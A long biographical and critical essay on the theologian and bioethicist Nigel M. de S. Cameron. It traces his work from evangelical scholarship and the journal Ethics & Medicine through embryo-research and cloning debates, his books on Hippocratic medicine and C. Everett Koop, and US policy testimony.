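# Nigel M. de S. Cameron: From Evangelical Bioethics to Technology Policy

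## Theological training and the founding of Ethics &amp; Medicine

Nigel M. de S. Cameron is a British-born theologian and bioethicist. He wrote his doctorate on the history of biblical scholarship, ran an evangelical study centre in Edinburgh, and started the journal *Ethics & Medicine* there. In the 1990s he took up a post at an American seminary, and he later taught at a law school and founded a think tank in Washington. His main posts:

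- Rutherford House, Edinburgh (Warden): 1981 to about 1991
- *Ethics & Medicine* (founding editor): from 1985
- Trinity Evangelical Divinity School and Trinity International University, Illinois: 1990s
- Chicago-Kent College of Law: 2000s
- Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies (C-PET), Washington: from 2007
- University of Ottawa (Fulbright chair): 2016

The contributor note *Nigel M. de S. Cameron, PhD, MBA* lists Cameron's positions from Trinity onwards. The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity (CBHD), a Christian centre in Illinois, last updated it in August 2017. The same text appears under his articles on the journal's website, so the two count as one source.

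Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. The word was still fairly new when Cameron took up the subject. In *Ethics & Medicine* (1990), the Dutch doctor Karel Gunning called it a recently coined notion covering both medical ethics and the ethics of biomedical research. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and personal conversion.

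The Warnock Report of 1984 was the British government's first full response to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had made IVF work in 1978, and public argument grew with the number of patients. The *Daily Mail* offered to raise money for a research building but backed out once people began to debate the morality of the work, according to *Infertility*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers. The health department turned to the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and giving the embryo some protection in law. Opponents of research could quote the recommendation for legal protection. On the day the Commons debated the report, one MP presented a petition from some 250 people in and around Margate who welcomed that recommendation (Hansard,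 1984).

### Studies and early books

Cameron has degrees from Cambridge and a doctorate from Edinburgh, according to *Nigel M. de S. Cameron*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center. He wrote his thesis at New College, Edinburgh, on how British scholars changed their minds about the Bible in the nineteenth century. Part of it became a 440-page book, *Biblical Higher Criticism and the Defense of Infallibilism in 19th-Century Britain* (1987). Higher criticism is the study of who wrote the biblical books, when, and from what sources, using the methods historians apply to any other ancient text. Infallibilism is the belief that the Bible does not err. Cameron wanted to know how higher criticism had displaced infallibilism so quickly.

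Eryl Davies sets out Cameron's argument in *Biblical Higher Criticism* (2022), a long and friendly review published online by the evangelical network Affinity. The dispute over biblical criticism began in earnest in 1860 with *Essays and Reviews*, and in 1901 the critic George Adam Smith declared that the critics had won. Cameron thought the conservatives had lost partly because of their own allies. The Cambridge scholars Lightfoot, Westcott and Hort applied critical methods to the New Testament and reached fairly traditional conclusions, which made the method look harmless just before others applied it to the Old Testament. The publisher T & T Clark issued a series meant to support the conservatives, but many readers first met the critics' ideas in its rebuttals.

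The conservatives' favourite argument was that Christ cannot err and that he spoke of the Old Testament books as the work of their traditional authors, so the critics must be wrong about authorship. Critics replied that Christ had adapted his words to his hearers, or that in becoming human he had accepted limits on his knowledge. Cameron thought these replies failed to answer the argument. He concluded that it nevertheless disappeared from theology because it depended on an agreement about the New Testament that was already breaking down. In his account, the two sides differed in their starting point and method, and the critics, who prevailed, had never properly examined their method. He was harshest about William Robertson Smith, a critic who claimed to keep his church's confession of faith. Cameron thought Smith had kept the word "infallibility" only by making it meaningless. He later brought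 the same suspicion of compromise to the embryo debate.

His other early books dealt with Genesis. He edited *In the Beginning* (1980) and wrote the 123-page *Evolution and the Authority of the Bible* (1983). He stated his position most clearly in a 1982 survey, *Talking Points*. He reasoned that anyone who holds the Bible infallible must admit that it might contradict what most scientists think, and must side with the Bible if it does. But he also told Christians never to turn their backs on facts, "biblical or scientific", and left open what Genesis teaches. Tony Garland praised the 1983 book's clarity in a *Book Review*. The American Scientific Affiliation, a group of Christians with scientific training, published a less favorable review in *Science in Christian Perspective*. The reviewer listed it among books whose readers would never learn of the mounting difficulties in the creationist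 position.

### Rutherford House and the Medical Ethics Project

Evidence independent of Cameron confirms that he was Warden of Rutherford House. *Rutherford House*, a history by Highland Theological College, which later took over the centre's work, records that the minister William Still, the theologian Sinclair Ferguson and others set up a trust in 1981 and appointed Cameron as the first Warden. They wanted a base for evangelical scholarship because so few evangelicals taught in the universities that trained Church of Scotland ministers. Two American sisters paid for most of the house. It opened formally in February 1983, and Cameron stayed about ten years. He also signed *Can We Believe The Bible Today?* (1984) as Warden.

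According to the college's history, the house set up a Medical Ethics Project because Cameron, its Warden, had an academic interest in the field. BioCentre's *Our story* says that the project's first public event was a conference on the Warnock Report, held in London and Edinburgh in 1984, soon after the report was published. The participants included the ultrasound pioneer Ian Donald, the theologian Thomas F. Torrance, and John Marshall, who had sat on Warnock's committee. Later events covered AIDS, infanticide and patients in a persistent vegetative state, and in 1986 the project organised a lecture tour by the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop.

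In 1991 the project became the Centre for Bioethics and Public Policy, based in Westminster. Cameron chaired its board, as CBHD's *Chair of the Center's Advisory Board* notes. In 2006 it became an independent think tank, now called BioCentre. Cameron is one of BioCentre's trustees, so its claim to have been "one of the earlier centres" in the field is partly his own. But there is a published record of the early work, including *Embryos and Ethics* (1987), a collection Cameron edited, which Rutherford House published and the secular *Journal of Medical Ethics* reviewed.

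### The first issue

In his opening editorial, *A New Arrival* (1985), Cameron described the journal's aims and format as modest and promised a forum on a base "that is recognisably Biblical". He asked readers for articles, news and prayers. In a second editorial, *Medicine and Mores* (1985), Paul Buxton, a consultant dermatologist in Fife and Edinburgh, called the publication a newsletter and hoped it would unite Christians who cared about ethical issues.

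Most of the issue was about Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother of ten who had gone to court against government guidance that let doctors give contraceptives to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The judge had ruled against her in July 1983. In *Doctors and the Gillick Case*, O. R. Johnston (1985) argued that a doctor who prescribes the pill to a healthy girl is treating no ailment, and so is hardly making a clinical judgement and has no special authority in the matter. Johnston was research and education director of CARE, a Christian campaigning body with a draft bill on the subject ready for Parliament.

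Two replies followed. In *A General Practitioner's Response* (1985), Huw Morgan, a Bristol family doctor, agreed with nearly all of it. He differed a little over confidentiality, which Johnston had dismissed as a red herring but Morgan thought central for a conscientious doctor facing discipline. The most careful piece was *A Legal Comment* (1985) by Alan Gamble, a Glasgow law lecturer. He thought the judge was probably right that some under-16s can consent to treatment. He also noted that if prescribing made the doctor an accessory to a crime, as Gillick argued, a parent's permission would not change that. But he objected that the judge had folded the separate question of parents' responsibilities into the question of consent. The three men reasoned differently, but all of them wanted Gillick to win, and nobody in the issue argued the other side.

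Sources disagree on when Cameron founded *Ethics & Medicine*. He told a US Senate subcommittee in 2001 that it was 1983 (*Senate Hearing 107-499*), and the Berkley Center repeats that year. The journal's own history, *About*, gives "since 1984", while librarians at RelBib and the Wellcome Collection date the first volume to 1985. In the articles themselves, Cameron wrote of appearing "in the year of the Warnock Report", which is 1984. Johnston placed the July 1983 judgement in "July of last year" and treated the appeal, due in November 1984, as still to come. The contributors were therefore writing in 1984 for an issue dated 1985. The year 1983 can at most refer to a plan, and 1985 is the date to use.

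Britain already had a journal in this field, the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which Edward Shotter founded in 1975 with Alastair Campbell as its first editor. Both were clerics, one Anglican and one Presbyterian, but they were careful to make clear that the journal was neither religious nor partisan, as Campbell, Gillon, Savulescu and colleagues (2013) recall in *The Journal of Medical Ethics and Medical Humanities*. Cameron, by contrast, made his journal openly Christian. Its first subtitle was "a Christian perspective on issues in bioethics", and the word "Christian" stayed on the cover until 2001, by which time CBHD was a co-sponsor. Readers knew the writers' perspective, and Christian doctors got a place to argue among themselves. However, an article could rest on premises that most of the profession did not share, and the first issue included no one to challenge them.

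### The Durham Union debate

Opponents do appear in one item, *The Warnock Debate* (1985), Cameron's report of a debate at the Durham Union Society, a student debating club. Two members of the journal's editorial board proposed the motion "This House would not interfere with the natural beginnings of human life" just before the issue went to press. Cameron was the journal's editor writing about his own side, and he gave the opposing speeches only in paraphrase.

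The organisers had promised Robert Edwards, but he could not come. A senior gynaecologist who sat on the ethics committee of Bourne Hall, Edwards's clinic, took his place, with a Cambridge law lecturer as seconder. The proposers argued that the embryo is biologically and genetically a member of the human species from fertilisation, and therefore deserves the respect we give other humans. The gynaecologist "reacted violently", saying that if this were so he would be a murderer, and that he was not one.

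The proposers answered that they had not brought up murder. Murder requires an intention to kill a human person, and the trouble was that their opponents did not see the embryo as a person. This reply means that the researcher acts without malice, but it does not address the stronger half of the objection. If an embryo has the same claim to respect as an adult, destroying one is as grave as any other killing, whatever the researcher believes. Yet few people react to the loss of an early embryo as they would to the death of a child, and the proposers needed some reason to distrust that reaction.

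They appealed to history, arguing that societies have often treated whole groups of human beings as non-persons, and cited recent evidence that the Japanese had experimented on prisoners of war. The comparison does show that when people stand to gain from not seeing a person, their failure to see one is poor evidence that no person is there. But the prisoners could feel pain, dread what was coming and object to it, and their captors had to disregard all of that. An embryo in its first two weeks has no nervous system, so someone can deny that it is a person without disregarding anything of the kind. Part of this difference is apparent in Cameron's own wording. He described the groups as losing their standing "despite their appearance of human status", and an early embryo has no such appearance.

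The analogy with the prisoners supports protecting the embryo only if experimenting on them was wrong because they belonged to the human species. If it was wrong because of what they could suffer and lose, the same rule does not protect the embryo. The analogy assumes that species membership was the reason, without arguing for it. Buxton's editorial has the same gap where it claims that a human embryo "either is, or is not, a human being". Hardly anyone disputes that the embryo is biologically human, but people disagree about what follows from that.

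The bioethicist Arthur Caplan raised another difference when he testified alongside Cameron in 2001. He told the Senate subcommittee that embryos are at best possible persons, because many carry genetic errors that will stop them developing and a frozen embryo cannot develop while it stays in the freezer. This is a good objection to arguments based on the embryo's potential. The Durham proposers based theirs on species membership, so they could have accepted all of Caplan's facts without giving up their argument.

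The gynaecologist also made what Cameron called "interesting admissions" about the 14-day limit. He reportedly said that it existed because researchers could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory any longer, not because of the first stirrings of sentience, and that they would soon ask for 21 days and then 28. His seconder, who had argued a narrower case, was plainly embarrassed. If the remark was accurate, it helped Cameron a good deal, since a limit set by current technique will move when the technique improves. But this was one man's opinion, and the Warnock committee had based the limit on the appearance, at about day 15, of the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's axis. He was also wrong about "soon", because Parliament wrote 14 days into law in 1990.

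The motion passed by 97 votes to 93, with 12 abstentions. Speeches from the floor had heavily favoured it, and many students went further than the proposers and rejected IVF itself. One woman, the mother of a teenager with Down's syndrome and the daughter of a man who had suffered at the hands of the Japanese, spoke of her revulsion at those who would dispose of the abnormal. Cameron suggested that the vote was closer than the speeches because those who had thought hardest opposed IVF, while "the unreflective" assumed that new developments must be good. A simpler explanation is that people with strong feelings ask to speak. The motion was also vague enough to attract anyone uneasy about test-tube babies, whatever they thought an embryo was, so the four-vote margin is weak evidence of support for the proposers' main claim.

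Cameron wondered whether the result might be "an augur of the public debate". It seemed so for a time, when the Commons voted for Enoch Powell's Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which sought to stop embryo research. But the bill never became law, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 allowed research under licence. In his autumn editorial in *Ethics & Medicine* that year, Cameron called the Act "a disaster for the moral health of the nation". He blamed a long campaign by scientists, much of it at public expense, and their new word "pre-embryo". He also blamed his own side, the pro-life movement, for putting far too little of its money into serious research, and offered Rutherford House's new Centre for Bioethics as "one little response".

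## Trinity, the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, and two books about doctors

In the early 1990s Cameron moved from Edinburgh to Trinity Evangelical Divinity School, a seminary north of Chicago. *Soundings In A Theology Of Medicine* (Cameron, 1993) lists him as associate professor of biblical and systematic theology and associate dean for the academic doctoral programmes. By the time CBHD published the introductory issue of its periodical *Dignity*, he also chaired the systematic theology department and taught in the bioethics programme. The seminary became part of the new Trinity International University in 1995. CBHD's 2017 contributor note calls him Distinguished Professor of Theology and Culture at the seminary and "first Provost", or chief academic officer, of the university. He cannot have been provost before 1995, and the note is the only source for the word "first". Trinity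 Western University took ownership of the seminary in January 2026 and now runs it from Langley, British Columbia (Trinity Western University, 2026). CBHD has moved to LeTourneau University in Texas.

The 1993 article suggests what Cameron wanted to do at Trinity. He thought the pro-life movement's political hopes had been thwarted and its rhetoric was growing shrill, and he accused evangelicals of a "studied inattention" to the theology of medicine. He regarded Joseph Fletcher's lectures of the late 1940s as probably the first work of bioethics. Fletcher wanted to overturn a series of Jewish and Christian convictions about medicine, yet he declared that only Christian theology could provide the proper setting for the subject. To Cameron, that declaration showed how far public discussion had since moved.

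John Kilner, an ethicist who also taught at Trinity, was CBHD's founding director and stayed until 2005, while Cameron, who never ran the centre, chaired its advisory board. Some accounts say Cameron was later a senior fellow there too, but the centre's 2017 note lists him as a guest contributor and does not mention that title.

CBHD co-sponsored *Ethics & Medicine* while Cameron was still the journal's general editor and also chaired the centre's advisory board. The arrangement gave the new centre an established journal and gave the journal an American partner. Kilner and Cameron also edited a volume of conference papers with the physician David Schiedermayer, and Cameron wrote the opening essay. According to Ransom Fellowship's *Bioethics and the Future of Medicine*, the book began a series "deeply grounded in the excellences of the Hippocratic tradition" as Christians had interpreted it.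 In 2025 the centre was still promising its conference audience a "Judeo-Christian, Hippocratic point of view".

Cameron returned to the Trinity campus for that conference and gave a plenary address, "Biotech Promises, and Biotech Perils: A Quarter-Time Report", on 27 June 2025. CBHD hosted the conference, and its later report, *Living in the Biotech Century*, calls him "one of the founders" of the centre. According to the report's summary of the talk, Cameron recalled a scientist who had told a House appropriations committee that, with enough money, researchers could cure cancer by 2010. Cancer rates have fallen, but he attributed this mostly to less smoking and earlier detection. He concluded that biotechnology, bioinformatics and nanotechnology had not brought the radical changes that people expected at the start of the century.

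He is right about the cancer forecast, but the general verdict is too sweeping. That same morning another speaker, Maureen Condic, had described how the gene-editing tool CRISPR was transforming genetic research. Cameron spent the rest of the talk on tactics. He said cloning and the patenting of embryos had drawn the pro-life movement into questions beyond abortion, and that its members now had to work with people who disagreed with them about abortion.

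### The argument of *The New Medicine*

Cameron published his main book on doctors before CBHD existed. Hodder & Stoughton brought it out in Britain in November 1991 as *The New Medicine: The Revolution in Technology and Ethics*. The American edition, *The New Medicine: Life and Death after Hippocrates* (1992), has the better-known subtitle. The book is about what Cameron calls Hippocratic medicine, which is bound by the ancient oath to heal and never to kill. Home's *Missing Hippocrates* (1992) set out the argument for readers of the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*, and Cameron gave his own short version there in *Doctors Under Oath* (1995).

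He starts with the world before the oath. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had observed that in primitive societies the doctor and the sorcerer tended to be the same person, with the power to kill as well as to cure. She called the oath a turning point in history because it completely separated killing from curing.

The oath did this through the promises a new doctor made. In Smith's translation, published in *The Oath of Hippocrates* (1892), he swears by Apollo and the other gods to honour his teacher like a parent and to treat patients for their benefit. He also promises to "give no deadly medicine to any one if asked", and not to give a woman a pessary to cause an abortion. Cameron thinks the oath joined skill to moral commitment so closely that the commitment became part of what it means to be a doctor. For him, this makes medicine a profession, which he defines as a job that rests on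 a moral vision its members openly share. Without such a vision, he thinks, a doctor is a technician who does what his customers tell him.

Cameron also thinks it important that the promise is an oath, in which the doctor calls on the gods to witness it and to punish him if he breaks it. After the crimes of Nazi doctors, the World Medical Association tried to restate the tradition in its 1948 Declaration of Geneva. Cameron called this "a pallid affirmation made by the physician in the presence of man alone". The declaration also replaced most of the flat prohibitions with words like "respect" and "honour", which he thought invited later revision.

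Abortion and euthanasia break the oath because its text forbids them, but Cameron's larger complaint is that they make killing part of the healer's work again. He regards them as symptoms of the wider collapse of a moral tradition that had held fairly steady for centuries, so he told Christians in 1995 that changing the abortion law would not be a cure.

He says medicine has replaced the old duty with the relief of suffering, and now habitually asks whether a patient's quality of life is good enough. Evangelical Bookshop's description of *The New Medicine* calls relief of suffering a "weasel concept" because it now includes the suffering of relatives, doctors and society at large. A dying or disabled patient may then become the cause of the suffering to be relieved. Home reports Cameron's conclusion that the change pushes aside "those who are weakest and most powerless in the clinical situation",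 and that medicine cannot survive it as a profession.

Cameron's remedy was for Christians to copy the first Hippocratics and build an alternative form of medicine, held together by a shared commitment to the sanctity of life. This fits awkwardly with his hopes for the whole profession. If the oath gets its power from being sworn before God, a doctor who does not believe in God cannot simply take it up again. The 1995 article seems to accept this, since it asks Christians to form their own community and act as the conscience of everyone else.

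The history of the Declaration of Geneva partly supports him. In the 1948 version, doctors promised to respect human life "from the time of conception". The association changed this to "from its beginning" in 1983 and later dropped that phrase too. But the original wording was specific and still did not last, so vague language was not the only problem. It is also hard to show that an appeal to God would have saved the clause once most members no longer agreed with it.

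### Objections to the Hippocratic case

Criticism of the book came from others; Home, who was on Cameron's side, raised no objections. He called it "outstanding and stirring" and recommended it as a manifesto for Christian medical ethics.

The Hippocratic oath did not describe how ancient doctors behaved. Abortion, infanticide and suicide were commonly accepted in classical Greece, as Cameron himself says. Eubios' *Shaping Genes* mentions laws against abortion in Assyria and Persia, but also prescriptions for abortive drugs in Egyptian papyri. Nobody can be sure that Hippocrates wrote the oath.

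Cameron replied that the oath began as a minority's manifesto for reform, which makes it all the more relevant to doctors who are now in a minority themselves. This works well as encouragement, but it goes further than the historical evidence. The 1995 article admits that almost nothing is known of Hippocrates' life, then credits him with ousting "the liberal establishment of his day".

The reply also weakens his main claim. If Greek doctors who supplied abortive drugs were practising medicine, however badly by his standards, then medicine existed without the oath and could presumably outlive it. Cameron would do better to make the narrower, checkable claim that patients will stop trusting a profession whose members are allowed to kill. His 1995 remark that Americans generally still trusted their doctors does not support this claim, since the Supreme Court had made abortion legal across the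 country more than twenty years earlier.

A second objection concerns patient autonomy, the principle that patients should decide what happens to them. The web journal Public Discourse concedes that the oath can sound paternalistic to modern ears, as if the doctor were the final judge of treatment. The objection also has a historical side. The review *The New Medicine and the Old Ethics* discusses the work of the historian David Rothman, who traces modern bioethics to a scandal in 1966, when the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 cases of published research that had abused human subjects. On this account, outsiders came to supervise medicine because doctors had failed their patients while the tradition Cameron admires was supposedly still in force.

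Cameron answers that a doctor who must do whatever the customer wants is a technician. He adds that life is a gift which patient and doctor hold in trust together, so neither may end it. The point about technicians is a good one when a patient demands something. A right to a lethal drug requires somebody to supply it, and a doctor can reasonably say that supplying it is not a doctor's job. But much of what people mean by autonomy is the right to refuse treatment or to know that they are part of an experiment. Doctors can respect both rights without becoming technicians, and Beecher's cases show why they should. The argument that life is a gift held in trust will persuade people who already believe in a giver.

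Most people think that relieving suffering is a large part of a doctor's job, but the oath never mentions it. According to Home, this was deliberate, to keep any other duty from competing with the duty to do no harm. That infers a lot from an omission, and the promise to treat patients for their benefit could easily include relieving their pain. Cameron makes a stronger point when he asks whose suffering counts. A law can address this by counting only the patient's suffering, and only at the patient's own request. Oregon's assisted-suicide law, which voters had approved the year before his 1995 article, was written that way.

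So he must also claim that such limits will not hold. Canada offers some evidence. At the 2025 conference the physician Ewan Goligher described how its law first required that death be "reasonably foreseeable" and was later widened to people with disabilities. Lawmakers also voted to include mental illness but have postponed that step. These extensions came quickly, but all of them still depend on the patient's own request, so they do not show the slide towards relieving relatives and society that Cameron most feared.

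His most alarming example is Nazi Germany. CBHD's *The New Medicine*, a publisher's summary of the 2001 reprint, quotes him as saying that the profession tends to follow fundamental shifts in society's values. The German case supports this, and it should worry anyone who trusts doctors to resist a bad government by instinct. It also counts against the oath as a safeguard, because German doctors abandoned a tradition many centuries old within a few years.

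### C. Everett Koop

Cameron's second book about a doctor is a biography of C. Everett Koop. They met through the 1986 lecture tour, when Koop was Surgeon General, and became friends. Koop died in 2013 at 96. Some years later, Cameron was surprised to find that nobody was writing a biography of him. He checked with Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist and an old friend of Koop's, and Fauci didn't know of anyone either.

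The University of Massachusetts Press published Cameron's *Dr. Koop: The Many Lives of the Surgeon General* in spring 2025. Cameron (2025), in *The first Koop biography*, says the book took four years, at least two of them more or less full-time. He spoke to around 120 of Koop's friends and relatives and spent weeks in archives. UBC Press' *Dr. Koop* (2025), the Canadian distributor's description, advertises "hundreds of interviews", but Cameron's lower figure is more reliable unless he interviewed many people several times.

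The book tries to explain why many of Koop's critics and supporters changed their minds about him. When Ronald Reagan chose him in 1981, liberals, women's groups and much of the public health profession objected because he strongly opposed abortion. By 1989 many of them were praising him, and conservatives who had backed him were calling him a traitor. He had attacked the tobacco companies, reached out to gay men as AIDS spread, and refused to campaign on abortion. He had also looked for a compromise in the "Baby Doe" dispute over whether hospitals could withhold treatment from disabled newborns. Cameron argues that Koop was above all a physician committed to saving lives, and that both sides had misread him.

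This explanation fits AIDS and smoking, since both were killing large numbers of people and a doctor who wanted to save lives had no reason to care which party he annoyed. It fits abortion less well, because Koop believed that abortion ended a human life, and a duty to save lives ought to have made him campaign harder against it. The distributor's description explains this by his respect for scientific evidence and for the office he held. Those are believable additional motives, but here they seem to have held him back from acting on his duty to save lives. The historian Randall Balmer suggests another motive in his endorsement of the book, saying that Koop's achievements were probably driven by "his monumental ego".

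Most of the published praise for the book consists of endorsements like these, which the publisher collected. At least two independent reviews exist, both favourable. Mark Davenport wrote BAPS's *Book Review Dr Koop* for the British Association of Paediatric Surgeons, which had given Koop its gold medal in 1971. He mostly retells the life, including Koop's early work on separating conjoined twins and the embarrassing end, when the health website Koop founded at 82 collapsed in debt. Marx, in *Dr. Koop*, a notice for Foreword Reviews, admired the anecdotes and the efficient structure. He also noticed how hard it was on the family that Koop spent his weekends caring for homeless people, away from his own children. Neither reviewer asks whether the duty to save lives explains what Koop did in office.

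Koop resembles the doctor described in *The New Medicine* in several ways. He opposed abortion on principle, spent his surgical career treating sick infants, and defended patients others tended to neglect. His refusal to campaign is consistent with the oath, which governs what a doctor does to patients and does not require him to lobby. The compromise over Baby Doe is harder to reconcile with the book's ideal. Cameron admired the oath for its absolute prohibitions and distrusted the softer language that replaced them, yet he presents Koop's willingness to negotiate over disabled infants as part of what made him a good public servant.

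The two books also differ over what keeps a doctor honest, which is a promise made before God in the first and largely science in the second. Koop followed the science even where it disappointed his religious allies. Cameron sees no conflict between faith and science, and wrote that Koop "proved himself a faithful Christian by taking science seriously". But the policies that made Koop famous do not depend on the disputed parts of the oath. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman who supported abortion rights, came to regard him as a hero for his work on tobacco and AIDS. A doctor who rejected the oath's ban on abortion could have fought tobacco and AIDS just as hard. Koop is a good example of a Hippocratic doctor, but his career is weak evidence that medicine needs the Hippocratic oath.

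## Embryo research, cloning and work for the US government

On 1 August 2001 Cameron testified before the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education. The subcommittee drafts the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and it was considering whether federal money should pay for research on embryonic stem cells. Scientists obtain these cells by taking apart an embryo in its first week, and they hoped to grow them into replacement tissue for patients. The House of Representatives had voted to ban human cloning the day before. Senator Arlen Specter, who presided, openly supported stem cell research, but according to the U.S. Senate record he wanted the subcommittee to hear every point of view.

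### The testimony

In his written statement, *Testimony of Nigel Cameron, Ph.D* (2001), Cameron began with spare embryos left over from fertility treatment. Senator Bill Frist had suggested allowing research only on these. Cameron thought this limit would not last. Until recently, he said, people had widely agreed that nobody should make a human embryo in order to destroy it, and a *Washington Post* editorial had called the practice "unconscionable". Yet the Jones Institute, a fertility centre in Virginia, had just announced that it had done this. Cameron also argued that anyone willing to destroy a spare embryo must value it so little that nothing will stop them from creating embryos for research.

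He then declined to use an argument popular on his own side. Two weeks earlier Richard Doerflinger had told the same subcommittee, on behalf of the Catholic bishops, that the research was "illegal, immoral and unnecessary", wording also found in the title of Doerflinger (2001), *Human Embryo Research is Illegal, Immoral, and Unnecessary*. Many opponents called it unnecessary because stem cells from adults might do the same job. Cameron agreed that they might, but he regretted that the debate had come to depend on this. He was prudent, because an opponent who relies on this argument loses it if adult cells prove inadequate.

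Cameron admitted that the benefits of embryo research "may be great", but he held that benefits cannot by themselves justify the means, and that a civilised society will refuse to do some things "though the heavens fall". He told the senators that human dignity, the worth every person is held to have simply for being human, is "finally indivisible".

His most ambitious claim was that people can oppose this research without believing that an early embryo is a full human person. He offered three grounds: we do not know whether the embryo has full human dignity, so we should be careful; its potential to become a person deserves profound respect; or the fact that it belongs to our species may be enough to set it apart from everything else in a laboratory.

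Caution is harder to recommend when patients might die because of it, as Cameron had just conceded they might. A careful person would therefore have to weigh how likely it is that the embryo has full dignity against how much the patients stand to lose, but Cameron had ruled out that kind of weighing. Caution also protects spare embryos less than others, since a clinic that keeps them from researchers will usually store them indefinitely or throw them away.

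Michael West, who ran the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology, told the senators that he had once held the cautious view himself but gave it up after studying embryology. An embryo can split into identical twins until about day 14, so in his opinion no individual exists before then. The possibility of twinning is a problem for the view that one particular person is present from fertilisation, though a single organism that might divide is still a single organism until it does. Twinning also does not settle how much an embryo matters, which was the uncertainty Cameron was talking about.

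Specter pressed Cameron on whether embryos have potential if they are too malformed to develop or have no womb to develop in. Cameron replied that the potential is built in, and that a malformed embryo dies sooner, as everyone dies eventually. But an embryo that cannot develop has no potential to respect, so he needed some other reason to protect it. Arthur Caplan, on the same panel, compared embryos to blueprints, which are not houses. The comparison is a little unfair, because an embryo in a womb more or less builds itself and a blueprint does not. Still, the potential to become something rarely brings the rights of already being it; a medical student, for example, is a potential doctor but may not prescribe drugs.

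Cameron ended up relying on species membership. He told Specter that he was not arguing that the embryo was a person, only that it was a member of the human species. The proposers at Durham had taken the same position in the Warnock debate. In the mild form Cameron gave the senators, the claim is hard to deny, since a human embryo plainly differs from a mouse embryo. But neither he nor the Durham proposers explained why belonging to the species would mean that nobody may ever destroy an embryo.

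More generally, his middle ground is a weak basis for an absolute ban. If an embryo deserves some respect but less than a person, a good enough reason might outweigh that respect. Caplan and his colleague Glenn McGee shared this position. They wrote that one need not be "pro-life" to see that destroying embryos requires an ethical justification, and then they supplied one. An absolute ban needs something much closer to full personhood, which Cameron said he did not have to prove. He was right that people with many different views of the embryo can oppose the research, but few of those views justify banning it in all cases.

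### The case for the research

Caplan justified the research by comparing it to organ donation. Doctors may not kill one patient to save another, but after a death they may ask whether some good can come of it. By his estimate, American clinics had at least 100,000 frozen embryos, and none had a realistic chance of becoming a child after four or five years in a freezer. Finding out whether the research worked would take fewer than 200 embryos. He and McGee concluded that the needs of people who were paralysed, demented or dying should count for more.

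The weakness in Caplan's comparison is that an organ donor is already dead, whereas the researcher ends the embryo's development. He could reply that no person dies, but then the comparison depends on whether the embryo is a person, the question it was meant to avoid. The numbers are better support for his position, because if the embryos will never develop whatever anyone decides, the research takes very little from them.

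West made the medical case. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any cell in the body and can multiply indefinitely in a dish. A patient's body might reject cells from someone else's embryo, so he wanted to use cloning as well. A scientist would remove the DNA from an egg, replace it with DNA from the patient's skin cell, grow an early embryo, and take matching cells from it. Nobody had yet done this successfully in humans, and Caplan and McGee cautioned that the whole field was "at best a promise".

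The witnesses agreed more than their speeches suggested. Nobody defended cloning a baby, although West only leaned towards a ban. McGee had resigned from the ethics board of West's company after the company hid from him a project to clone an endangered ox. Cameron said such boards were in effect public relations, and he called for public regulation of the industry. West accepted that some regulation would be appropriate.

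### What the law later allowed

The line Cameron thought naive held in US federal funding. Later that August President Bush allowed funds for research on roughly 70 existing cell lines, as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Stem Cell Research Subject of Subcommittee Hearing* reports. In 2005 Specter and Senator Tom Harkin proposed a more generous bill, but it covered only cells from embryos donated by fertility patients, according to the institute's *Panel Hears Testimony on Stem Cell Research*. The House passed an identical bill, and Bush vetoed it in 2006. When the Obama administration widened funding in 2009, it kept the restriction to embryos left over from fertility treatment.

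Restrictions were much weaker outside federal funding. New Jersey legalised cloning for research in 2004, and Californians voted that November to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, including cloning. Christianity Today's *U.N.: No Cloning* (2005) lists the New Jersey law among its related stories. No federal law stopped private laboratories from making embryos. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* criticises the country for still lacking a comprehensive policy on cloning.

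Britain went further, but not in the sequence Cameron described. The 1990 Act let licensed researchers both use spare embryos and create new ones, so neither permission led to the other. Parliament's later approval of cloning for research is better evidence for his argument. That approval was already in place when he testified, as West pointed out to the senators.

He also read his opponents fairly well. Caplan and McGee preferred to use frozen embryos, but they opposed a ban on research cloning, and McGee said he had no objection in principle to creating embryos for research. Cameron was wrong to say "inevitable", because American lawmakers who cared little for his premises kept federal money from crossing the line for years.

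### Colson, Chicago-Kent and two books

After the hearing, Cameron worked on biotechnology with a Christian campaign in Washington and at a law school in Chicago. Charles Colson, a former aide to President Nixon and founder of the ministry Prison Fellowship, led the campaign. By August 2002 Cameron was director of the Council for Biotechnology Policy at Colson's Wilberforce Forum, according to Christianity Today (2002). Colson chaired the council. Cameron was also dean of the forum, according to a guest biography at Fox News.

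He also chaired the Center for Bioethics and Culture, a separate campaigning network. In *Cloning at Christmas*, written for the center's readers, he asked them to pray that the incoming Congress would "speak for human dignity in biotechnology". The House backed a cloning ban again in 2003, but the Senate again failed to pass it.

Cameron was a research professor of bioethics and an associate dean at Chicago-Kent College of Law. BioCentre says he co-founded the Institute on Biotechnology and the Human Future in 2003, and InterVarsity Press lists him as its president. He directed a nanotechnology centre at the same university until 2008.

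InterVarsity published *Human Dignity in the Biotech Century: A Christian Vision for Public Policy* (2004), which Cameron edited with Colson. The essays discuss genetics, embryo research and the remaking of human beings, and what Christians should want from the law. *How to Be a Christian in a Brave New World* (2006) covers many of the same subjects for ordinary churchgoers. His co-author, Joni Eareckson Tada, has been paralysed since a diving accident in her teens. Supporters of stem cell research hoped to help people like her, so her opposition was hard to dismiss as indifference to the sick.

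In *The Prospects for 2006*, a 2006 column for *Christianity Today*, Cameron sorted the field's challenges into taking life, making life and faking life. Taking life meant abortion and euthanasia, and making life meant cloning, designer babies and inheritable genetic changes. Faking life covered artificial intelligence, brain implants and perhaps humanoid robots, and he thought it "may yet emerge as 'the big one'".

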